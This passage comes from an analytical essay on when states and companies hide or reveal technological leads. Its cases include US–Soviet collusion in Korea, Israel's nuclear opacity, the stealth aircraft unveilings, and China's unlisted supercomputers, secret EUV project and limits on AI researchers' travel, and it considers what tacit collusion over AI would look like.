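- Neither would gain more from exposing the secret than it would risk.

For the last condition, suppose that exposing the rival would bring a benefit B in propaganda or support from allies, and that with probability q it would force an escalation with a loss of L. Silence is the better choice when B is less than q × L. If the loss would be 20 times the benefit, a government does better to keep quiet whenever the chance of escalation is above 5%. Collusion is therefore easiest to sustain when the feared outcome is catastrophic, as a world war would have been in 1951.

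Collusion also has a drawback that the comparison leaves out. E-International Relations quotes Carson's warning that it creates a moral hazard, because a government that expects its rival to keep quiet may be more willing to intervene. The same expectation could make a government more willing to start a secret weapons program.

### Israel's undeclared bomb

Israel has never officially said that it has nuclear weapons, a policy usually known as opacity. American intelligence concluded in the late 1960s that Israel could make them, and in 1969 the Nixon administration debated whether to press it to stop. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, favoured doing so and warned on 14 July that failing to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy" with it, according to History News Network.

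Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, gave Nixon a different recommendation a few days later. In *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (Kissinger, 1969), he recognised that the program might have gone too far to stop, according to the archive's summary. He also argued that public knowledge of an Israeli bomb was "almost as dangerous as possession itself". Disclosure might prompt the Soviet Union to give the Arab states a nuclear guarantee, strengthen its hold on them and increase the danger of American involvement, according to Ynetnews, which quotes him. The United States ideally wanted to halt the program, and at a minimum to keep Israeli possession "from becoming an established international fact".

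Few cases have evidence of motive as good as this memo. But in it Kissinger was explaining why the United States should help hide the weapons, and it doesn't show why Israel wanted to. Avoiding American pressure was an obvious reason for Israel to hide them, whatever it expected its neighbours to do.

According to Burr, Nixon opposed pressuring Israel and was willing to tolerate Israeli nuclear weapons as long as they stayed secret. In September 1969 Nixon met Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, alone at the White House. They left no public record of their agreement, so historians have reconstructed it from later documents and events. In the usual account, Israel agreed not to test a weapon or declare that it had one, and the United States agreed to stop pressing it to give up the program. American visits to Dimona, the site of Israel's reactor, soon ended.

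This was an explicit understanding between two friendly governments, even if they did not write it down, rather than tacit collusion between rivals. American officials hoped for something closer to tacit collusion from Moscow. They thought Arab states would certainly try to match an openly nuclear Israel, and that the Soviet Union might not want to pay for the effort. According to Fox News' *Newly released documents show Nixon White House concerns about Israeli nukes*, they concluded that the Soviets might "have an incentive not to know", which would have given Moscow a reason to leave the subject alone too.

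### When an enforcer hides a violation

Carson later studied this case with Allison Carnegie. In their model, one state breaks a rule, such as the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons. A second state, the enforcer, detects this and can expose it. A third state doesn't know about the violation and may break the rule too if it finds out. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, they explain that the third state may feel directly threatened, or may conclude that many states break the rule and that doing the same would bring little disgrace.

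Whether an enforcer should expose a violation depends on whether exposure would make the violator back down. If it would, publicity helps to organise punishment and reassures everyone else. If the violator would continue anyway, publicity can only lead to more violators. Slides by Carnegie and Carson (2014) use this distinction to classify American decisions about other countries' nuclear programs.

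| Risk that other states follow | Violator likely to back down | Violator unlikely to back down |
|---|---|---|
| High | Publicised: North Korea, Taiwan, South Korea, Iraq after 1990 | Obscured: Israel, India, Pakistan, Iraq before 1990 |
| Low | Publicised: Algeria, Libya | Publicised: Brazil, Argentina |

Iraq is the most useful entry because it appears twice, so its location and neighbours can't explain why the Americans treated it differently the second time. But its relations with Washington changed completely when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and after that the United States would have had more reason to embarrass it in any case. Carnegie and Carson also see a long-term danger in concealment, since states that suspect an enforcer of hiding violations may stop trusting the rule.

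### Did opacity restrain Israel's neighbours?

The American documents are forecasts and contain little evidence of what Egyptian and Soviet leaders thought. The Soviet Union never publicly offered the Arab states the nuclear guarantee that Kissinger feared, but it may not have wanted to anyway.

Egypt had known enough to worry since at least December 1960, when President Nasser said, soon after the Dimona reactor became public, that Egypt would obtain nuclear weapons if Israel did. With Egypt already suspicious, Israel's opacity could at most spare Egyptian leaders from having to answer an open challenge. It probably also preserved some of the bomb's deterrent value, because neighbours who strongly suspected Israel had nuclear weapons had to plan for them.

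The order of events suggests other causes mattered more in Egypt. Egypt signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, a year before Nixon and Meir met, and ratified it in 1981, two years after making peace with Israel. A bomb would have been very expensive, and by then Egypt depended on American aid. In 1986 the Israeli technician Mordechai Vanunu gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Dimona, and there is no sign that Egypt responded with a weapons program. The Washington Times (2009) notes that Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert hinted publicly at the arsenal in 2006. Israel kept its policy after both episodes, so neither shows how Egypt would have reacted to a formal declaration or a test.

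Opacity did not stop Iraq and Libya from seeking nuclear weapons, though Iraq also had Iran to worry about. At most, the evidence suggests that opacity made restraint politically easier for governments that already had reasons not to build a bomb.

### What would count as collusion over AI

No one has documented tacit collusion over AI, either between developers or between Washington and Beijing. Two companies that both keep quiet about their best unreleased models are not necessarily colluding, since each may be protecting its own work. They would be colluding if one learned of the other's model and could have revealed it, but kept quiet for fear that the news would harm both, for example by bringing in regulators. An internal message giving that reason would be good evidence. An open agreement to slow development would not count as tacit collusion, because its members want others to know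 about it.

Companies may find such silence harder to keep than governments did in Korea. A developer could gain customers or recruits by exposing a rival, and would risk much less harm than a world war. More people would also know the secret. If each had an independent 5% chance of exposing it each year, a secret shared by two people would have a 90% chance of lasting the year, and one shared by 20 would have a 36% chance. Winter-Levy similarly criticizes Carson's book for giving little attention to how commercial satellites, smartphones and private investigators have made covert action easier to expose.

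In the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, the closest parallel to Korea would be a government that learns from its intelligence service that the other side has a much more capable model, and hides this from its own legislature to avoid demands for a crash program. Schuessler's objection applies here, because a government that thought the race would decide its future would have little reason to hold back.

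In Korea, each side could see whether the other was escalating, because a wider war would have meant more aircraft and new targets. A government that hides a rival's AI lead from the public could still secretly spend more to catch up, and the rival may not be able to tell.

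## Stealth aircraft: when a state hides a weapon and when it shows it

A government that hides a new weapon must also decide when to reveal it. The United States faced that decision with stealth aircraft, which reflect so little radar energy that air defences struggle to find them. It hid the F-117, a small attack aircraft, for five years after the plane entered service, then unveiled it in the same month as the much larger B-2 bomber. Some strategists now cite the two unveilings as a way to make a rival waste money, whereas hiding a lead is meant to give the rival no reason to spend.

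### From secret research to public display

In the 1970s the Soviet Union spent about 15% of its military budget on air defence, according to Mahnken. The Vietnam War and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war had shown that ground defences could inflict heavy losses on attacking aircraft, so DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for studies of an aircraft that radar could barely detect. Lockheed built two test aircraft under the code name Have Blue. In tests against real Soviet radars they were almost undetectable, and in November 1978 the Air Force started a program to build the F-117.

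The research did not stay secret for long. In June 1975 the trade magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the agency was funding a fighter or attack aircraft meant to evade radar. Later articles described the contract with Lockheed and the first test flights in little detail.

On 22 August 1980, during a presidential campaign, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced a new technology that "alters the military balance significantly". The program's managers were shocked. Mahnken says the announcement was made because critics were attacking President Carter for cancelling the B-1, a bomber without stealth, and because the F-117 would soon need budgets too large to hide. For the next eight years the Pentagon clearly understated its progress, admitting that it was pursuing stealth but not that it had an aircraft in service.

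| Date | Event | What the government told the public |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | The F-117 makes its first flight | Nothing |
| October 1981 | Northrop wins the contract for the B-2 | The names of Northrop and its main subcontractors |
| October 1983 | The F-117 enters service | Nothing |
| June 1986 | Members of Congress suspect that secrecy is shielding the B-2 from scrutiny | The B-2 program's total cost |
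| 10 November 1988 | The Pentagon unveils the F-117 | That the aircraft exists |
| 22 November 1988 | The Air Force displays the first B-2 | What the bomber looks like |

The Air Force ranked security above performance, schedule and cost in its instructions for the B-2, and Mahnken reports that this added perhaps 10–15% to the bomber's cost. Secrecy also limited how the Air Force could use the F-117. In 1986 commanders nearly used the aircraft in an attack on Libya, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reluctant to reveal that it existed.

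After 1980, secrecy could do little to avoid alarming the Soviet Union, because Brown had already announced the stealth program. The design, the number of aircraft and how soon they would be ready remained secret. That suggests officials mainly feared copying and countermeasures. Mahnken likewise describes the aim as delaying an effective Soviet response.

### The Soviet response

Soviet specialists followed Western press coverage of stealth closely. According to The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*, the CIA found in an August 1988 memo that 40% of the references to Western press reports in Soviet writing on stealth were to one journalist, Bill Sweetman. The CIA thought that the Soviets probably understood the American programs well and had begun one of their own. The Soviets also tried to buy secrets. In 1981 the FBI found that a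 Hughes engineer had sold them information on the B-2's radar, and in 1984 it arrested a Northrop engineer for trying to sell more.

The start of the Soviet stealth program is hard to date. In 1984 CIA analysts felt certain that there had been none in the 1970s. *Soviet ‘Stealth’ Plane Believed Spotted*, a February 1986 wire report in the Los Angeles Times, cited an industry newsletter's claim that the Soviets had been working to reduce the radar signature of their fighters for at least five years. That would put the start at about the time of Brown's announcement, but a newsletter is a weak source, and the earlier press reports could also have prompted the program.

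Mahnken, citing the historian Peter Westwick, writes that after the F-117 entered service the Soviet military raised its air-defence budget by 8% a year to pay for new radars, missiles and interceptors. If the increase began in 1983, it started five years before the United States unveiled the aircraft. The Soviets may have been reacting to Brown's announcement, to leaks, or to the improved B-1 that the United States was openly building. Weinberger claimed in 1987 that the American ability to penetrate Soviet airspace had already forced the Soviets to invest the equivalent of more than $120 billion in air defence. He was defending his budget to Congress, and older bombers must account for most of that sum.

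The extra money did not quickly produce a defence against stealth. According to Mahnken, the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Stealth* (1985) predicted that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable for at least a decade. In 1988 the agency still had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth.

### Slantchev's model of feigned weakness

A hidden weapon or army is no help in negotiations, and China accepted this disadvantage in Korea in 1950. It wanted to stop American forces from taking over the North, and a visible army might have deterred them, but it moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea in secret. Soldiers who had to march by day were ordered to stand still when aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who moved. In late November, American commanders still estimated that they faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese troops, and they launched an offensive that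 the Chinese defeated.

*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) argues that China had contradictory incentives. A strong state wants to look strong while bargaining, to get a better deal, but if war comes it would rather have looked weak, so that its opponent prepares less. If China had shown its army, American aircraft might have destroyed it before it could fight.

In his model, a state that may be strong or weak demands a share of a disputed prize, and its rival accepts or refuses. If the rival refuses, it decides whether to pay for extra arms, and then the two go to war. Suppose the state's chances of winning are as follows.

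| | Rival does not arm | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State is strong | 90% | 65% |
| State is weak | 20% | 15% |

Suppose arming costs the rival 10% of the prize's value and war costs each side another 5%. Arming is worthwhile against a strong state, because it cuts that state's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, but not against a weak one. Under Slantchev's formula, the rival will arm if it thinks the state is more than 25% likely to be strong.

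Suppose the rival initially thinks that strength and weakness are equally likely. A weak state demands 42.5% of the prize. A strong state demands 80% two-thirds of the time and 42.5% the rest of the time. The larger demand reveals its strength, so the rival will arm if it refuses. After the smaller demand, the rival is only 25% sure that it faces a strong state, so it doesn't arm. In one version of the equilibrium, the rival refuses the larger demand about 81% of the time and the smaller one half the time. The strong state can then expect about 64% of the prize whichever demand it makes. The smaller demand gets it a worse deal if the rival agrees, but a much better war if the rival refuses, because the rival hasn't armed.

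Slantchev finds that strong states feign weakness less often when surprise is worth more. If the strong state's chance of beating an unarmed rival rises from 90% to 95%, the rival has more to lose by being unprepared, so it arms once it sees more than a 20% chance that the state is strong. The strong state then feigns weakness only a quarter of the time. A weapon that would devastate an unprepared enemy, as stealth aircraft might, therefore gives that enemy a reason to prepare on slight evidence, and Soviet planners had evidence of stealth in Brown's public statement.

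The model covers a single crisis in which the rival can arm after talks fail. But air defences take years to develop, so a state that hides a weapon in peacetime may keep its rival unprepared for years, even if the secret eventually leaks. Slantchev also suggests that democracies may be at a disadvantage in a crisis because they struggle to conceal their resolve. The 1980 election campaign suggests that they also struggle to conceal weapons.

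### Which secrets a state can afford to reveal

Some weapons lose almost all their value once an enemy understands them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, contrast these with an ordinary tank or missile, which still works if the enemy has heard of it. They propose that the decision to reveal such a secret should depend on whether the state has other ways to do the same job and how easily the rival could counter it. A state should hide a capability that it can't replace and that a rival could easily counter, and can safely reveal one when the opposite is true on both counts.

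After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about it. The United States had other sources of intelligence, and changing the communications of the whole Soviet air-defence force would have been slow and expensive.

Green and Long's main evidence is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States kept its success secret because it had no good substitute for the warning that tracking gave and expected the Soviets to counter it easily. A spy ring led by John Walker revealed the secret. Long said on the International Security podcast (2021) that the Soviets then built longer-range missiles so that their submarines could stay in protected waters near home. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of its ability to find them. This time American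 admirals discussed it openly in Congress, because they believed the Soviets would have great trouble building quieter submarines.

One former official told Green and Long that the aim was to discourage the Soviets by showing them a mountain too high to climb. Long thinks the disclosures were fairly effective, but the Soviets had responded to the earlier leak by redesigning their force. Revealing a lead is much safer when the rival has no good remedy.

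Stealth met the theory's condition of being hard to counter by 1985 at the latest, when the CIA predicted that the Soviets would remain vulnerable for a decade. It was also becoming less of a unique asset, since the United States had cruise missiles and would have 100 improved B-1s by May 1988. But the theory doesn't explain why the Pentagon waited until November 1988 to make its announcement. The Reagan administration had accused Carter of playing politics by announcing stealth just before an election, so it delayed its own announcement until just after one.

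A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, argues against Green and Long's article that concealing and revealing are not an either/or choice. He adds that total secrecy can make a weapon less useful even in war, because its operators get too little realistic practice. Green and Long had themselves described a case that combined the two. The Pentagon reportedly let the Soviets learn that stealth worked while feeding them false information about the technology. Their evidence for the deception is a claim by one of its architects, so the deception's effect is uncertain.

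Another danger is that the technology will spread. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange that began as a response to Green and Long's article, discusses this risk. The risk complicates the two tests, because a rival that can't counter a weapon may still be able to copy it, and so may countries that were not the intended audience. Using a weapon in war can also spread knowledge of it. After Serbian missiles shot down an F-117 in 1999, the Serbs reportedly gave pieces of it to Russia.

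### Revealing a weapon to make a rival waste money

Mahnken's case for selective disclosure goes further than Green and Long's, because he wants the rival to respond. A government might exaggerate how close a weapon is to service, or display an abandoned project so that a rival spends money countering it. In Kim and Poggi's patent race, by contrast, the leader gets its rival to waste effort by hiding a discovery.

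His best example of such waste is the Soviet response to American aircraft designed to fly very high and fast, including the XB-70 bomber. The Soviet Union started two very expensive programs to counter them, the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile. The United States never deployed most of the aircraft and switched its bombers to low-altitude attack, against which the new Soviet weapons were little use. But Mahnken gives no sign that American officials planned this. They changed their minds about how to attack after the Soviets had already spent the money.

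A deliberate attempt to mislead the Soviet Union had less clear results. In 1983 and 1984 the United States tested an interceptor meant to hit a ballistic missile warhead. The test directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that Soviet observers would think it had scored a hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for the deception to work. For the fourth test, the directors removed the explosives but made the target easier for the interceptor's sensors to find, and the interceptor hit it. Officials dropped the deception partly because discovery would have damaged the American reputation for technical superiority. Soviet leaders took American missile defence seriously, but Mahnken reports that they found an expensive competition unattractive, which suggests they were discouraged more than drawn into wasteful spending.

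In a 2021 article, Mahnken describes the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 as part of a decades-long effort to impose costs on the Soviet Union. His longer study supports this less strongly. It shows that American officials expected bombers to push the Soviets into spending on defence. But it attributes the timing of the disclosures to elections and budgets, and it classes stealth as a secret program rather than an example of selective disclosure. Most of the known Soviet spending also seems to have come before the unveilings.

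### When a leader should want its rival to spend

A leader benefits when a rival spends money on an expensive defence rather than on copying the weapon. The United States built only 59 production F-117s and 21 B-2s, while the Soviet Union had thousands of miles of border to protect. Mahnken advises revealing weapons that are slow and costly to counter, particularly if the leader already has its next step ready.

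Where the rival finds the money also matters. If air defence took 15% of a fixed Soviet military budget and grew by 8% a year, it would take about 22% after five years. Everything else, including the forces that threatened the West, would shrink from 85% to 78%. If the Soviet government raised the total budget instead, the United States would face better air defences and no fewer tanks or missiles. The leader must also be able to afford the competition. Mahnken notes that the Soviet economy was a fraction of the size of the American one, and warns that an approach that worked against Moscow is unlikely to work against China unless each round costs China much more than it costs the United States.

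The argument is weakest when both sides are racing for the same breakthrough, because money the rival spends on catching up directly reduces the lead. In the worked example at the start, a leader with an unaware rival had a 71% chance of winning. If a misleading disclosure sent half of the rival's effort into a dead end, the leader's chance would rise to 83%. If it alarmed the rival into doubling its effort on the real problem, the leader's chance would fall to 56%. Disclosure is therefore better than silence only if the risk of alarming the rival in this way is below about 43%.

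A leader has to know its rival's scientists and officials well to estimate that risk. The United States had unusually good information of this kind in the 1980s. Adolf Tolkachev, a senior engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985, and his reports helped the CIA judge how long the Soviets would need to respond to stealth. Mahnken thinks the United States understands China and Russia much less well today.

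## China: from "hide your strength" to unlisted supercomputers

In 2002 the Pentagon's first public report on Chinese military power quoted *taoguang yanghui*, a maxim associated with the former leader Deng Xiaoping. The Pentagon translated it as "hide our capabilities and bide our time", which seemed to recommend hiding a lead. General Xiong Guangkai, a former deputy chief of the Chinese general staff, counted six more reports with the same wording by 2009. He called the translation inaccurate in *熊光凯:西方对中国韬光养晦一词翻译不准确* (2010).

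### Deception or modesty

Several prominent Chinese writers say the maxim recommends modesty. Yang (2011), in *Diplomatic words of wisdom*, translates it literally as "hide brightness, nourish obscurity" and explains it as keeping a low profile. He recalls an American diplomat asking when China would show the sword it was hiding under the table. Zhao Qizheng, a former head of the Chinese government's information office, also denies that the phrase describes a trick. But Global Times' *Context, not history, matters for Deng's famous phrase* notes that other scholars say classical writers used it to mean a strategic ruse.

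The Carnegie Endowment (2010) described two interpretations of "hide your strength". In the generous one, China concentrates on its economy and avoids making others afraid of its rise. In the sinister one, it avoids alarming its neighbours until the right moment to strike. China has a reason to keep quiet about its strength in both, so the disagreement is about what it intends to do later.

The maxim may never have been official policy. Yamazaki (2022) argues that the Foreign Ministry and the policy thinker Zheng Bijian promoted it to restrain hardliners at home, including the army, and that Chinese leaders have been wary of mentioning it for fear of criticism. Yamazaki also describes other writers who think Xi Jinping has replaced it with a different principle. If Yamazaki is right, the phrase is better evidence of a dispute among Chinese officials than of why any particular program was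 secret.

### Two reactions to fear

A country that reveals an advance may prompt its rival to do more research or impose sanctions. In the worked example at the start, sanctions that halved the leader's speed would reduce the leader's chance of winning by exactly as much as alarm that doubled the rival's speed, but the race would take twice as long on average as it would with the faster rival.

To keep a rival from speeding up its research, a leader has to hide the achievement from the rival's scientists and funders. Avoiding sanctions mainly requires hiding what foreign officials need to justify and target them, such as who made a machine and which imported parts it contains. The leader can stop hiding these details once it no longer needs the imports. A country can also fear sanctions when it is behind, as China was in two of the cases below.

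### Made in China 2025

In 2015 China's cabinet, the State Council, published Made in China 2025, a plan to catch up with foreign rivals in ten sectors, including robotics, aerospace and clean-energy cars. *Facing U.S. blowback, Beijing softens 'Made in China 2025' message* (Martina, Yao and Chen, 2018) reports that by June 2018 the Trump administration had made the plan a central complaint in a trade dispute and was threatening tariffs on up to $450 billion of Chinese imports. Free Malaysia Today's version of the same Reuters story (2018) adds that the administration was considering barring companies with at least 25% Chinese ownership from buying American firms with "industrially significant technology".

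Chinese officials then began telling the media not to mention the plan. WRAL's *As Trade Fight Looms, China Turns Censors on Its Own Policies* reported that it was unclear how many outlets had received this order. In *"Made in China 2025" Unmade?*, Eliot Chen studies the official coverage and concludes that the plan's sudden disappearance from it was probably a direct response to the worsening trade dispute after March 2018.

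The name also disappeared from government documents. In 2016 the State Council had promised priority support to local governments that promoted the plan. Its new guidance in December 2018 left the plan out, according to The Daily Star's *Beijing eases back on 'Made in China 2025' amid trade talks*. The Macau Daily Times noted that the two main economic reports of March 2019 did not mention it, though the previous year's reports had featured it prominently.

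The policy continued under other names. Caixin Global's *China Sticks to High-Tech Overhaul, Despite Drawing U.S. Ire* (2018) reported that the government would keep moving state capital into the same high-tech industries. South China Morning Post's *Beijing no longer requires local governments to work on 'Made in China'* concluded that the December guidance had dropped the plan "in name only".

An unnamed local official said that officials had been told to stop mentioning the plan because "the Americans don't like it", according to an article reposted by the Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group. This account is second-hand, but it fits the timing, since the Americans were threatening tariffs and investment limits. None of these reports suggests that Beijing feared more American research. Dropping the name may also have been an easy concession in the trade talks.

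The omissions had little chance of concealing the plan, which had been public for three years, and foreign reporters noticed each one almost at once. China was also playing down an ambition rather than a lead, since it was behind in many of these industries. It now states its aims in computing much more openly. Its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for more high-performance computing and a national network to share it, according to Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026).

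### The machines missing from the TOP500

China probably hid a lead in supercomputing. The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers since 1993. To enter, operators run a standard calculation called Linpack and submit the result. China first took the top place in 2010, alternated with the United States and Japan over the following years, and held it in 2017.

In March 2021 two Chinese supercomputers passed one exaflop, a quintillion calculations a second, on the Linpack test. The Next Platform, a trade publication, confirmed the results that October and called the machines the first in the world to reach that speed. China did not submit either machine to the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers.

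Specialists soon knew about the supercomputers anyway. The Next Platform had first heard of the results in April. The teams also competed for the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, with scientific work done on the machines. Tom's Hardware's *China May Have Unmatched Supercomputer Abilities, Third Exascale Machine Apparently Online* identifies them as OceanLight in Wuxi and Tianhe-3 in Tianjin, and cites a report of a third.

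Outsiders had no official measurement of the two machines. In 2022 Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, said he had received no Linpack results for either, according to South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*. China's own ranking of its 100 fastest computers didn't provide a measurement either. Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024* gives the combined speed of all 100 as 1.406 exaflops, less than the two missing machines would have contributed by themselves.

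Dongarra is also the best source on the motive. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese researchers told him they weren't permitted to submit results and the aim was to avoid American attention. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that China had faster machines than the American ones at the top of the list. Asia Financial, summarising the interview, reports that Beijing feared tougher American action if it boasted about them. This is hearsay, though from someone with unusually good contacts. The state newspaper Global Times came close to confirming it in *Supercomputing becoming a 'covert war?'* (2024), which blamed American measures for the secrecy.

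The fear had a clear basis, because the US Commerce Department had already stopped five Chinese supercomputer makers from buying American components, as MIT Technology Review reported. In April 2021, a month after the two exascale tests, the department restricted the laboratories and suppliers behind both machines.

China may have had other reasons for its silence. People who spoke to The Next Platform suspected that it did not want to take first place only to lose it within months to Frontier, an American machine then nearing completion. Another suggestion was that China left the list to make it worthless as a measure of national strength. The Next Platform could not confirm any single reason. Its source at a Chinese facility was already complaining in April that the engineers would get no recognition, so the decision had been made by then, perhaps before that month's sanctions.

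China's choices about what to disclose are better explained by a fear of sanctions than by a fear of speeding up foreign research. Foreign scientists could learn from the prize papers that the machines existed and did useful work, which was the news most likely to make them ask for funding. China withheld the detailed specifications and the official result, which would have made headlines. The United States was also building several exascale machines by then, so there was less room for the news to speed up its work.

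If China stayed silent to avoid sanctions, it had little success. The United States imposed sweeping controls on advanced chip technology in 2022, and in March 2023 it restricted Inspur, a large Chinese supercomputer maker, according to DIGITIMES. The United States might have done more if China had advertised its lead, but these controls had wider aims than supercomputing.

Accounts of when China left the list differ. Jon Peddie Research (2026) dates China's last Linpack submission to 2019, Tom's Hardware says the country withdrew its fastest machines around 2021, and The Standard's *China beats US with worlds fastest supercomputer* says China stopped submitting in 2023. Some of the difference may arise because smaller commercial systems continued to appear after the flagship machines stopped.

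### China returns to the list

In June 2026 a previously unlisted Chinese supercomputer, LineShine, entered the TOP500 list in first place. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its speed as 2.198 exaflops, against 1.809 for El Capitan, the American machine it displaced. LineShine uses a Chinese network, operating system and custom processor. The head of one research firm told The Standard he was more surprised by China's decision to submit the machine and seek recognition than by its speed.

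The decision makes sense if China had been hiding its machines from sanctions. A country that can build a supercomputer without American parts has less to lose by revealing it. However, Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, describes the machine in great detail but notes that its designers have not stated who made the processor or by what process. The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* calls this the detail that Washington would most want to know, and mentions reports linking the chip to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. With that information, the United States could identify the factory and try to cut off its supply of equipment.

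Publishing LineShine's ranking revealed little about China's position in AI, the technology that worries Washington most. The supercomputer came fourth on a test of the less precise arithmetic that AI uses, and an American analyst told The Standard that it would not make the top five if the largest cloud companies entered their own systems.

LineShine remained first in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The top ten had not changed since June, so OceanLight and Tianhe-3 were still missing. Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026) reports that China had only 18 machines on the full list, against 163 for the United States. Meanwhile, Chinese state media were advertising LineShine and the country's total AI computing capacity, which an official said had grown by 146% in a year.

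### The secret lithography project

Making the most advanced chips requires extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, for around $250 million each. The United States began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to keep the machines out of China, and ASML says it has never sold one to a customer there.

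Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype chipmaking machine early that year. Its main sources, two anonymous people with knowledge of the project, said that former ASML engineers had built the machine by reverse-engineering the company's products. They said it generated extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters.

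The secrecy was much stricter than in supercomputing. Recruits received identity cards in false names and had to use those names at work, even with former colleagues they recognised. Huawei, which helped coordinate the effort, kept its teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing. China had been open about wanting its own chip industry, so the secrecy covered the project's progress and methods rather than its aim.

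None of Reuters' sources named the foreign reaction that officials feared, but the project depended on supplies that other governments could cut off. It took parts from old ASML machines, bought others second-hand and used export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Intermediaries sometimes hid the final buyer. The former ASML engineers also risked legal action over trade secrets. Fear of speeding up rivals' research is a poor explanation for the secrecy, because ASML was already far ahead, having built its first EUV prototype in 2001.

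The press did not report the prototype for most of 2025, and outsiders still disagree about how advanced it is. The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* quotes a Korean specialist who thinks a one-off demonstration is possible but mass production within a decade is unlikely. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, predicted that China would have its own advanced lithography tools by 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools* doubted that China was close to assembling even a prototype, which contradicts the Reuters account. Only an independent inspection or a working chip could settle the disagreement.

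By October 2026 Chinese companies were talking more openly about EUV equipment. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为余承东：中国正研发极紫外光刻设备* reports that Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, told foreign journalists that China was developing it but gave no timetable. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* reports that a start-up called Langdao Silex showed a light source at a Shanghai trade fair and claimed an output of 15 watts. ASML's commercial sources had reached about 250 watts by 2019. A firm that shows such a weak light source can attract customers and investors without alarming ASML.

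Work on older types of chip-making machine is also secretive. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had begun mass-producing lithography machines that use deep-ultraviolet light, the generation before EUV. The company had no website and had disclosed nothing about its operations, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. ASML's shares had fallen 8% when the first report of the machines appeared.

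In chip-making equipment, sanctions produced a catch-up response. The Korea Herald reports that export controls have pushed China to speed up its own EUV work, and ASML's finance chief has said that a proposed American law, the MATCH Act, would push it further. Sanctions meant to protect a lead also show the rival which imported technology it needs to replace.

### DeepSeek and the travel limits

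DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, publicized its advances instead of hiding them. In January 2025 it released models that it claimed matched or surpassed those of leading American companies at much lower cost, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. It let others download and use the models, and its chatbot topped the app-store charts.

Americans reacted immediately. On 27 January Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether cheaper models would need fewer chips. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. In April his administration required licences for exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls.

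Openness may have prompted both Trump's call to compete harder and the licence rule, which was a sanction. But American companies were already spending heavily on AI, and officials had other reasons to restrict chips. The sanctions also did not tighten steadily. By mid-2026 Trump was complaining that Beijing would not let Chinese companies buy a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, because it wanted them to develop their own, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*.

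The Chinese authorities responded to DeepSeek's success by guarding its people. Osawa and Liu's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* reported in 2025 that the company had restricted some researchers' foreign travel and that the provincial government was screening its potential investors. The Decoder added that it was unclear whether the company or the state had imposed the travel limits.

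Chinese officials had also begun advising leading AI researchers and executives not to visit the United States. According to GZERO Media (2025), the officials feared that travellers might reveal important information about China's progress, or that the Americans might detain them to gain leverage in negotiations. The first fear could be a sign that China was hiding its progress to avoid alarming rivals, but travellers who discussed that progress could also give away methods.

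Later reports point more clearly to theft and the loss of talent. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some leading AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed approval before going abroad. The story, carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, says a key aim was to prevent technology leaks. Beijing had just ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI firm that had moved from China to Singapore.

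The limits tightened that autumn. Exit rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 let officials stop people from leaving if they might endanger the country's industrial or technological security, according to 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips. Its sources expected the list of people covered to grow, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Travel restrictions can keep unpublished methods in the country, but they can't hide the abilities of a model that anyone may download. Beijing could also limit the release of its best models.

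## The Claude model that Anthropic held back in 2022

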